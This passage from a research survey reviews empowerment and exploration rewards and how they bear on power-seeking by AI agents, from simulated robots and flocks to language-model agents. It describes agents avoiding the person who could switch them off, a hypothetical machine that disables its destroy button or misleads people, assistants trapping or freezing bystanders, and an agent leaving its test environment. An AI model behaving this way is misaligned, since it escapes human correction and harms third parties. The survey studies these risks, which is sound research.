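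Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, explain that empowerment tends to steer an agent away from others it can't predict. In one of their simulations, a robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a certain distance. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside it, since the person might step closer. With a better model of where the person is heading, the robot can keep high empowerment nearer to her, as long as it stays out of her path. A robot that followed its empowerment here would keep away from the only person who can stop it, even though it was never rewarded for staying on.

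An agent's behavior depends heavily on what it assumes about other people. Salge and Polani describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that kept out of the human player's line of fire. It assumed that all the player's actions were equally likely, including shooting it. When its designers had it assume that the player would never kill it, it was less likely to flee.

### Groups of agents that maximize their own empowerment

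Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate empowerment for several agents at once. As in Zhao and colleagues' method for a single agent, they approximate the effect of actions by a linear formula with bell-curve noise. If each agent controls just one number, the empowerment of an agent is

E = ½ log₂ [1 + S / (N + I)],

where S is the variance that its own actions can produce in its future state, N is the variance of the sensor noise and I is the variance that the other agents' actions add. With S = 3 and N = 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit. If a neighbour's actions add I = 2, it has half a bit.

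The agents' empowerments depend on each other, because the actions one agent might take are noise for the rest. The program therefore starts with a guessed action distribution for every agent. It then goes through the agents in turn and gives each the distribution that conveys the most information while the others' distributions stay fixed. It repeats this until the distributions reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its own distribution alone.

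An agent chooses its actual moves using one of two policies. The egoistic policy picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for the agent itself, while the altruistic policy picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for one other agent, which the designer names. Under both policies, the agent assumes that the others do nothing during that step.

The smaller of the two test environments has two motorized pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent's empowerment takes into account only the angle of its own pendulum 1.3 seconds ahead. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weak one back. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. When both were very weak, neither swung upright.

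The strong agent got no reward for controlling the weak one, so its dominance was a side effect of controlling itself. This is a simple mechanical case of what Aubret and colleagues suggested about animals that try to dominate their pack. Shah and colleagues also report that a dominant agent in a very unequal pair generally had more empowerment than either agent had when both were upright. But the dominant agents had stronger motors, which raise empowerment by themselves, so this doesn't show that an agent would gain empowerment by holding down an equal.

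The second environment is a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed. Each tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours, and Shah and colleagues added a control that lets it steer. Without steering, the flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment over heading fell steadily. When every agent used the egoistic policy, the flock formed a band with two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher, and in this case no agent dominated the rest.

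What an objective counts affects groups as much as single agents. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock, which splits, with an earlier one by Charlesworth and Turner. Both objectives reward an agent for keeping its own options open, but in the earlier flock each agent tried to keep as many different views of its neighbours available as possible. Those agents stayed close together and moved in the same direction.

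A designer can also make harm the aim. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built an opponent for a dungeon game that maximizes

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its influence on what the player perceives.

The last term keeps the opponent close enough to the player to interfere. In earlier work, a formula that rewarded the player's empowerment instead of penalizing it produced a friendly companion. When Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the levels, the rules and the characters' abilities, the opponent adapted without any change to the formula. They judged this by observing its behaviour and did not measure it. The opponent differs from the robot at the doorway because its formula penalizes the player's empowerment, whereas the robot would lock the woman up only if that increased its own control.

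### When an assistant empowers only one person

All the agents above maximized their own empowerment, at least in part. An assistant that maximizes someone else's has no direct reason to gain control for itself, but it can still take control away from third parties.

The altruistic policy can help one agent while restricting the agents that help it. When the right pendulum acted to increase the left one's empowerment, the left one got upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so under the egoistic policy. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues picked one agent as the leader and had the other 99 maximize its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved in the opposite direction to the other 99, which all moved the same way and lost most of their own freedom to turn.

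Those 99 agents were following their own policy, whereas *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies bystanders who have no part in the arrangement between an assistant and its user. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each scores a point on reaching her goal, which then moves elsewhere. The assistant learns to move the boxes, and its reward is either the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards her inferred goal. Neither reward includes the bystander's interests.

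Yang and colleagues measure effective empowerment three steps ahead. A person takes one chosen action, everyone then moves at random for two more steps, and they calculate how much information the person's final position gives about her first action. They add up these values over an episode, discounting later steps. The assistant disempowers the bystander if her total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, with 100 layouts in each row.

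| What the assistant can do | It maximizes the user's empowerment | It pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

These percentages don't measure how much control the bystanders lost, and under Yang and colleagues' definition any loss counts, however small. If the percentages include every measured drop, an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could produce a figure near 50 per cent by chance. The layouts are also cramped, and the program that generates them searches for places to box the user in at the start. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often an assistant in a home or an office would reduce bystanders' control.

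The difference between the two objectives is more informative, particularly for the assistants that could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal freezes the bystander to stop her from interfering. The other assistant's reward is calculated on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping her. This explanation is plausible but untested. The 27 per cent figure may also be low partly because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which presumably sometimes freezes the bystander too.

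In the layouts with the largest losses, the assistants took control away from the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow passage and stood in it until the user wanted to come through. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because the user's goal never appeared there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when she tried to move near the user.

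More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. Among assistants that maximized the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues think such an assistant gets in the bystander's way less often because it has more ways to help the user.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before their goal counted. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the reward was the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often. With several bystanders,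 the assistant would have to know what each of them can do, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

### Machines that protect human empowerment

Salge and Polani propose human empowerment as a general guide for robots. They start from the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Robots can't reliably interpret words like "harm", so Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

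- For protection, they use the person's own empowerment, from her actions to what she later senses.
- For obedience, they use the capacity from her actions to what the robot later senses, which is high when she can reliably affect the robot.
- For self-preservation, they use the robot's own empowerment.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and shields her, so a robot maximizing her empowerment would go there without any instruction about lasers. The robot would also avoid standing right next to her, where it would restrict her movement. Salge and Polani present such cases as proofs of principle and say that their three measures are not a complete ethics for robots.

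Combining the three measures requires further choices. In a game simulation that combined several kinds of empowerment, enemies threatened both the player and her companion. The companion saved itself first and the player second, because the player had more health and could survive a hit. Salge and Polani defend this choice on the grounds that a player may well prefer to lose a little health and keep her companion. They conjecture that a robot maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would also preserve itself and respond to people, because a working robot that people can direct adds to what they can do.

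Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity says little about whether people can reach their goals and takes no account of human mistakes. They define a person's power as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals g that she might have. C(g) is the probability that she would reach g if she wanted it, discounted for delay, and it depends on a model of how people actually behave. The number ζ is greater than 1 and favours reliable success; they suggest 2. A person who can reach any of k goals immediately and with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

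The new measure penalizes unreliable options less than empowerment does. In the earlier choice between two ends that the agent can reach with certainty (A) and three that it reaches 80 per cent of the time (B), empowerment is 1 bit in A and 0.66 in B. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the new measure is 1 bit in A and 0.94 in B. With ζ close to 1, B would score higher than A. The designer therefore sets the trade-off between the number of options and control over them by choosing ζ.

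#### Whose power counts

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is −0.09, and no further gain for the first person can bring it above 0. Simply adding the two, as Yang and colleagues did with empowerment, gives 4 bits in both cases. With ξ = 3, taking away one person's last bit outweighs anything the machine could do for seven others who have 1 bit each.

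This protects a bystander much better than a plain sum, but it doesn't determine who belongs in the sum. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the score. One person with 2 bits of power scores 2, while two people with 2 bits each score 1. A machine could therefore raise its score by getting someone removed from the count. To prevent this, a designer would have to keep dead people in the sum with little or no power, and would need a rule for people who haven't been born. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human when the approach covers very many people.

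#### How far ahead to look

A short horizon is enough for a robot to stop someone from falling into a pit. But Salge and Polani point out that people often accept limits on what they may do now to prevent damage much later, as with environmental laws. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead would count such a law purely as a loss of freedom.

Heitzig and Potham include the whole future, with later power discounted. This requires a long-range model of how the world and its people will behave, and the designer still has to choose the discount factors. It also gives the machine an incentive to be paternalistic. An injury would reduce a person's later power, so Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to give her the means to harm herself only if it predicts that she most probably won't do so.

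#### What people value besides options

More options can make it harder to choose well. Heitzig and Potham give a formula for the best number of options to offer someone who makes mistakes. If she picks the option she wants seven times as often as any particular wrong one, and the parameter ζ is 2, the machine should offer her about six. A machine that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Their machine would also sometimes ask for confirmation, and in one example with a 10 per cent error rate, it asks once before carrying out an order.

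But Heitzig and Potham's measure gives every possible goal the same weight. If lamp patterns count as goals, the control panel from the earlier example raises the measured power of someone who only wants an exit. People also give up options on purpose, for example by making a promise, and this lowers their measured power unless the promise makes other goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the machine could weight goals by how likely people are to have them. It would then have to estimate what people want, which their approach was meant to avoid.

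#### Whether people can stop the machine

A machine that works to increase human power could still acquire power over people. Heitzig and Potham analyze a machine with a pause button and a destroy button. The machine usually leaves the pause button working, unless people would lose too much of its help or would press the button too often. But for most settings it disables the destroy button, because people would lose its help permanently.

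Heitzig and Potham also expect that the machine might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate, or do research that only it could understand and so gain more power than the people it was helping. They leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since the machine would produce them only if they raised its measure of human power. They offer proofs about small, idealized situations and informal arguments about larger ones, but have not yet tested the objective on a working system.

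## Are language-model agents trained on objectives of this kind?

Most of the agents described so far started with no information about their environments. Today's most capable AI systems are built on language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. A language-model agent works in turns, in which a program describes the situation in words, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result.

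Developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, usually by rewarding a correct answer or a finished task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that such rewards are typically sparse, because the model receives them only for its final answer. Researchers have therefore added novelty and coverage rewards to language-model training too. Researchers have mostly used empowerment for other purposes, such as measuring what an agent can do or training an assistant to help its user.

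### New text and new answers

Several of these methods reward a model for writing something it would not usually write. In *CDE* (2025), the bonus is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. If it gave every word a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11. If it gave every word a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. The method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward to stop the model from collecting bonuses for improbable nonsense. With a cap of one-fifth, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 0.2 extra. If wrong answers score zero, they earn no bonus, so the bonus can't help a model find its first correct answer.

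*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a term for the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which encourages longer chains of reasoning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases its bonus only on the final answer. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes that bonus as an upper-confidence-bound type, which shrinks as the model gives the same answer more often. Other methods listed in the 2026 paper use random network distillation or compare numerical summaries of the text, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses estimated visit counts.

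All these rewards concern what the model writes, not how many states of an environment it reaches. A model can prove a theorem in fifty different ways without opening a door, changing a file or learning what a button does. Varied reasoning does cover more states if the text so far is treated as the agent's state, but those aren't states of an external environment. It may also make the model better at solving problems, and so indirectly better at gaining control.

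### A penalty for seeing the same thing twice

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalized an agent for repeated observations. They trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, the agent has up to 50 steps to do a household chore by text command, such as finding a butter knife, cleaning it and putting it away. In WebShop, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product. After every action, the program checks whether the resulting text exactly matches an earlier observation from the same episode. If it does, the agent loses one-fortieth of the reward for success, but it gets no bonus for a new observation.

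If D of an episode's L observations are repeats, the agent has seen L − D different ones and lost D/40 of the success reward. Among episodes of the same length, the agent therefore loses least when it sees the most different observations. It can also avoid penalties by finishing sooner, so it has no reason to keep exploring once it can complete the task. An agent that repeats a failing command until time runs out can lose more than the success reward.

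Dupty and colleagues' agent completed 94.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks and 78.3 per cent of the WebShop tasks. The best competing method they list reached 90.6 and 67.1 per cent, but they took those figures from another paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. In a better-controlled test, they trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. In unfamiliar rooms, the penalty reduced the share of steps with a repeated observation from 61.8 to 36.6 per cent and raised the average number of locations visited from 4.9 to 6.9. The agent trained with the penalty also found the object it needed in 85.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.8 per cent for the other agent, and completed more tasks. They trained only one agent of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

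On WebShop, less repetition probably doesn't account for most of the agent's gain over a method called GiGPO. The agent's success rate was 13 points above GiGPO's published figure, but when Dupty and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves, it repeated itself on 43 per cent of steps, only slightly more than their agent's 41 per cent.

### Exploring before the task arrives

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained agents to explore without any task. For each environment they listed checkpoints, things a good explorer should discover, such as a location, an important object or a way to use it. The reward is the share of these checkpoints that the agent discovers. This is a coverage reward, but not an intrinsic one by Belikov's strict definition, because it uses a list that the agent can't see. The list also favours useful discoveries, so the reward contains hints about later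 tasks.

Ye and colleagues first measured how well existing models explored when asked to look around for up to 100 steps. In three text environments (household chores, science experiments and crafting), Qwen2.5-7B discovered an average of 22.2 per cent of the checkpoints. After training on task rewards alone, it discovered 12.6 per cent, largely because it stopped after about ten steps. The same training reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Ye and colleagues did not train, discovered 89.5 per cent, so a model can explore widely on request without their reward.

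They then trained both Qwen models on task rewards, on checkpoint coverage, or on a mixture of five task episodes for every exploration episode. The table gives the average task success rate when the agent started immediately and when it first explored and wrote itself a summary.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, immediately | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, immediately | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
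|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Coverage only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The coverage reward alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate, although the agent never received a reward for completing a task. It was much less effective than the task reward, and adding it to the task reward gained only about three points. Exploring first helped the agents that had trained for it and slightly hurt the others, probably because a poor summary hurt them more than having no summary.

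An exploration bonus can also fail to help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. An agent rewarded only for correct answers expanded its abilities more. However, the comparison is uneven because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. Before training, the model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left the bonus little to add.

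Some of this research comes from companies. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), which adds an exploration bonus to reasoning, comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, and some of Ye and colleagues work at the delivery company Meituan. Both papers propose methods, and neither describes how a company trained a model it released, so the papers don't show whether the developers of leading systems use such bonuses or, if so, how large the bonuses are and what counts as new.

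### Measuring a language-model agent's empowerment

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure empowerment without training any agent to increase it. They wanted a way to evaluate agents that doesn't require people to write large sets of tasks. Their quantity is a form of effective empowerment, the average of

log₂ [P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊ | s)],

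where s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s₊ is a state some random number of steps later. Suppose an agent on a web page clicks each of two links half the time, and each link leads to a different part of the site, where the agent then stays. Once we know which link it clicked, the probability of the part it ends up in rises from 0.5 to 1, so the click conveys one bit.

To estimate this from text, Song and colleagues collect transcripts of agents and extract triples of an observation, the action that followed and a later observation. A pretrained network turns each text into a list of numbers, and a smaller network shortens the list to 32. Different descriptions of the same situation should then get similar numbers. Further networks learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch, as the classifier in SEE learns to pick the right code. The estimate is the average difference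 between two scores from these networks, one using the current observation and the action, and the other using the observation alone. Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low, and some estimates are negative.

The estimate can also include correlations between actions and outcomes that the actions don't cause. The agents in the transcripts pursue many different goals, which aren't an input to the estimator. Suppose an agent always opens a map before going north and never before going south. Opening the map then predicts where the agent will end up, although it doesn't affect where the agent goes.

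Song and colleagues tested the method on two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also compute empowerment directly by counting. Across the states of these games, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly computed values. When a language model rephrased every description of the grid, direct counting failed because it treated each wording as a new state, while the new method stayed accurate. The method was less accurate on the rephrased Tower of Hanoi, with an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true value of 0.295, according to an appendix.

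Agents that could reason in writing before acting had much more empowerment. Without this reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The agent had the same moves available either way, so the drop was in effective rather than potential empowerment.

### Does empowerment predict success?

Song and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. On three of the sites, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more discounted reward (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). Across all 16 combinations of model and site, however, the correlation was only 0.39. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. Simple measures of variety, such as the entropy of the agent's visits, had lower correlations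 with reward, at 0.16 or below.

Discounted reward also differs from success because it favours agents that finish quickly. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o (17.1 per cent against 14.2 per cent), but its estimated empowerment was lower (0.39 bits against 0.71). All four models are much older than today's leading systems, so these figures don't indicate how much empowerment current agents have.

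In some cases the measure was clearly a poor guide to success:

- On the shopping site, empowerment was already fairly high and had no clear relation to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could reach the right pages but struggled to reason about prices once they got there.
- On the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment in 43 of 106 attempts, most often for the real Reddit. It reached many different pages this way, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help with its tasks.
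- In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, all three sizes of Qwen model failed at least 93 per cent of the tasks. The smaller ones invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages, so their estimated empowerment was higher than that of the largest model.

The error messages, like the lamp patterns on the control panel in the earlier example, don't matter for the task. Using this estimate as a training reward would risk teaching an agent to produce interesting errors.

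### An agent that finds a password

Song and colleagues also tested whether their measure could detect an agent gaining access to more resources. They made the agent log in to the shopping site's administration pages with a username and password listed on another page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, but failed on all 20 attempts without memory. GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 of its attempts.

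Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. This makes sense, because a correct username gives the agent no access until it also enters the password.

Song and colleagues present this as a case study of power-seeking, but the agent had to log in to do the administrative tasks it was given. The standard instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, identify the page that lists the passwords. The experiment is evidence that the measure can detect a moment when an agent gains access, which could be useful for monitoring. It doesn't test whether an agent seeks access it doesn't need, and Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't make an agent power-seeking.

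### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to increase its user's empowerment. The model suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often guess what the programmer wants and write a long block that she then has to correct. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

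The method relies on the fact that a choice can't convey more information than there is uncertainty about it, so a programmer has almost no influence when she types a line that anyone could guess. For each program in the training data, a language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the method selects the longest one whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer sets η. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 80 per cent, which allows three tokens (words or pieces of words) if each has a probability of 0.93. With η = 4, it is about 6 per cent, which allows 38 such tokens. The assistant then learns to reproduce the selected text and stop.

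This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without reinforcement learning. The program never computes how much control the user has after accepting a suggestion. Uncertainty about her next word only sets an upper limit on her empowerment, since a word can be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation.

Eighteen programmers tested Empower by using two assistants in random order, without knowing which was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower (η = 4), and the other was the original model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

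| | Empower | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted them less. But these measures don't show whether participants wrote better programs or had more control over the result. Another assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions might also have done well.

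Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with more alternatives in simulation, where another language model played the programmer. The simulated programmer solved almost three times as many problems on average with Empower as with an assistant fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. It could write only ten tokens per turn for at most 50 turns, which probably made good suggestions more useful to it than they would be to a person.

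### Has anyone trained a language-model agent to empower itself?

Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could create a general power-seeking agent by training an assistant to increase its own empowerment. They believe their method avoids this risk because it aims to increase the user's empowerment. An assistant that only completes code also has few ways to take control from anyone, unlike the box-moving assistants that sometimes disempowered bystanders.

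There seems to be no clear published example of a language-model agent trained to maximize its own empowerment, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a fast-growing literature. Song and colleagues describe training on their measure as a direction for future work. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) combines empowerment with a sampling technique often used with language models, but it uses empowerment to help an agent explore while learning a model of how states change, and that agent need not be a language model. Companies could also have tried such training without publishing the results.

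## What do cheap proxies imply about power-seeking by agents that cannot plan far?

Suppose a delivery robot would finish its rounds faster with a master key that is 40 steps away. If the robot wants power only as a means to its task, it has to discover that the key would help before it will fetch it. If it plans only ten steps ahead, and nothing at the end of its lookahead marks the key as valuable, it never goes there. By this reasoning, limited computation protects people, because an agent can't seek power for a goal unless it can work out that power serves the goal.

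In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) similarly thought that training an agent on a task was not yet dangerous, because the agent could not learn a sequence of actions complex enough to keep itself switched on against its designers' wishes. They expected better training methods to remove this protection.

Short-sightedness can even work against survival. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every action except down kills the player. An agent that maximizes only the reward for its first action will usually die, because four of the five actions are fatal. An agent that plans for the distant future should usually climb down, because it must be alive to achieve nearly any later goal.

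A stronger version of the reassuring view is that if planning is computationally intractable in general, perhaps no machine could plan well enough to take over the world. Turner replies that humans face the same limits. In 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win the war, and it would have been absurd to dismiss the danger because arranging supply lines to North America is a hard optimization problem. This reply rebuts the claim that no bounded agent can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a robot with a planning depth of ten is dangerous.

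### Agents that do not make optimal decisions

Turner and colleagues' earlier theorem concerned optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli show that agents also tend to keep their options open under a much weaker condition, retargetability, which means that someone could redirect the agent's decision-making procedure by changing its settings.

A version of *Pac-Man* with three possible endings illustrates this: a ghost catches the player, or the player eats a cherry or an apple. One decision rule takes a number from 1 to 6, lets the ghost catch the player if the number is 1, and otherwise saves the player. This rule doesn't plan or maximize anything, yet five of its six settings keep the player alive. A rule that picks an ending at random saves the player two-thirds of the time. A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, and no setting saves the player.

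More generally, a procedure is retargetable from death to survival if some rearrangement of its settings turns every choice of death into a choice of survival. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then the procedure chooses survival under at least n times as many settings as it chooses death. In the rule with six numbers, n is 5, because 1 can be swapped with any of the other five.

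These rules, including the random one, only pick an ending and leave something else to work out how to get there, which real agents must do themselves. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the distinction by contrasting turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. Their theorem covers an agent that chooses its destination badly, but only if the agent can reach it.

Whether changing the rewards can change a learning agent's behavior depends on how well the agent explores. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards outside the room therefore had no effect on what it learned, and rearranging them could not have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If that algorithm stays in the first room because keys are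 worth more than swords, it will leave to get a sword when the two rewards are swapped.

Their main text doesn't discuss rewards for keeping options open, but the example suggests how added rewards could matter. Burda and colleagues' agents, rewarded only for novelty, found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Once an agent can reach those rooms, rewards for the items in them can change what it learns. A novelty reward can therefore remove the limitation that the reassuring view relies on, even if it gives the agent no lasting interest in control.

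Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. An agent might share its designers' interests, or its training might not be retargetable in the relevant way. A reward shapes what an agent learns but does not necessarily become its goal, so they also have to speculate that different training rewards would give an advanced agent different goals.

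### The argument from proxies

If a cheap reward can stand in for foresight, an agent might acquire control without ever seeing what control is good for. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers of bounded agents have reason to add generic rewards, which do not depend on any particular task.
2. The generic rewards that turn out to be useful favour access, survival and resources.
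3. An agent trained on such rewards gains these things without working out why they are useful.
4. Therefore, a short planning depth does not rule out power-like behaviour.

Proxies can lead agents that cannot plan far to seek power, but this doesn't show that such behaviour is likely or that it would extend to power over people. Agents can also learn such behaviour without a proxy. Hafner's agent learned from Crafter's task reward to wall itself in at night. Proxies matter most where the task reward comes too rarely for an agent to learn such behaviour from it.

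#### Do designers have reason to add generic rewards?

The recency reward partly made up for the foraging bird's limited planning depth, so a designer can have good reason to add such a reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists empowerment among the rewards that guide exploration, and states that this kind of skill learning helps agents adapt quickly to new tasks.

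Instead of using a proxy such as novelty or empowerment, designers can help an agent that cannot plan far by rewarding intermediate steps of the task, training it on examples, or starting from a pretrained model. There is good evidence that such agents rely on proxies when they are trained from scratch in environments where rewards are rare. There is little public evidence that this is true of language-model agents, which usually train on task rewards.

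#### Do useful generic rewards favour control?

Some useful rewards have little to do with power. The recency reward only stopped the bird from repeating itself. A novelty reward gives an agent little reason to keep a key it has already used, and can draw the agent towards danger.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a paper on how children and adults learn about causes, argues that seeking novelty and information does not seem to be enough to understand an environment in a way that supports action. This gives designers a reason to prefer empowerment, which leads an agent to look for the relations it can control best, whether or not their outcomes are rewarding. If the paper is right, the generic rewards that best prepare an agent to act also come closest to rewarding power. However, agents in Crafter also learned to gather materials from novelty rewards, so the difference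 may be small in some environments.

A useful reward also favours different things in different environments. A designer who tries many rewards and keeps the one that leads to the most task reward will end up with one that favours resources if resources help with the task. Resources help in Crafter, but the bird's grid contains nothing to own.

No generic reward can suit every goal, either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, they work like this:

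- With a veto, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
- With a boost, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half, and each of the others has a probability of one-sixth.

An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the others worth 1, prefers the veto because it can expect 1 from the veto and 0.83 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the others worth 0, prefers the boost, which has an expected value of 0.5 compared with 0.33 for the veto. The position an unknown agent will prefer therefore depends on whether agents of its kind tend to be easy or hard to please.

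Empowerment is 0.42 bits for the veto and 0.21 bits for the boost, so an agent that maximizes empowerment takes the veto, even if the boost would have let it serve a hard-to-please designer better. Tarsney's result therefore weakens the case for any generic reward as a universal aid. But it doesn't make an agent with such a reward harder to predict, because anyone who knows the reward formula can work out which position the agent should prefer.

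#### Does the agent need to know why control is useful?

In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues' agents gathered materials and made tools without searching ahead. This is good evidence that an agent can acquire useful resources without reasoning about their uses, at least in a game where the designers measured empowerment by the agent's inventory.

*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most empowerment methods rely on an explicit model of how the environment responds. An agent that consults that model whenever it acts is still doing some lookahead, so a strict enough limit on planning would affect it too.

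A trained policy may only work in situations similar to those in training. An agent rewarded for collecting wood may learn to hoard it, but it won't learn from that reward that a person can switch it off. It could learn to resist being switched off if people did this during training and resisting them raised its reward. So the premise is plausible for survival and resources in a familiar game, but has much less support for power over people.

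### How the behaviour should differ

Both kinds of agent may fetch the master key, but they should behave differently in other situations. In the table, one agent is a capable planner that seeks control only to complete its task, and the other is a trained policy that receives a reward at every step for keeping its options open.

| Situation | Planner that seeks control as a means | Policy that gets a reward for options |
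|---|---|---|
| The task is over | Has no further use for control | Has a reason to keep it |
| Control would not help with the task | Ignores it | Pursues it anyway |
| Control has to fall before it can rise | Accepts the loss if the later gain is worth it | May miss the gain if its horizon is short |
| The route to control is new | Can work it out from a good model | May have no habit that fits |

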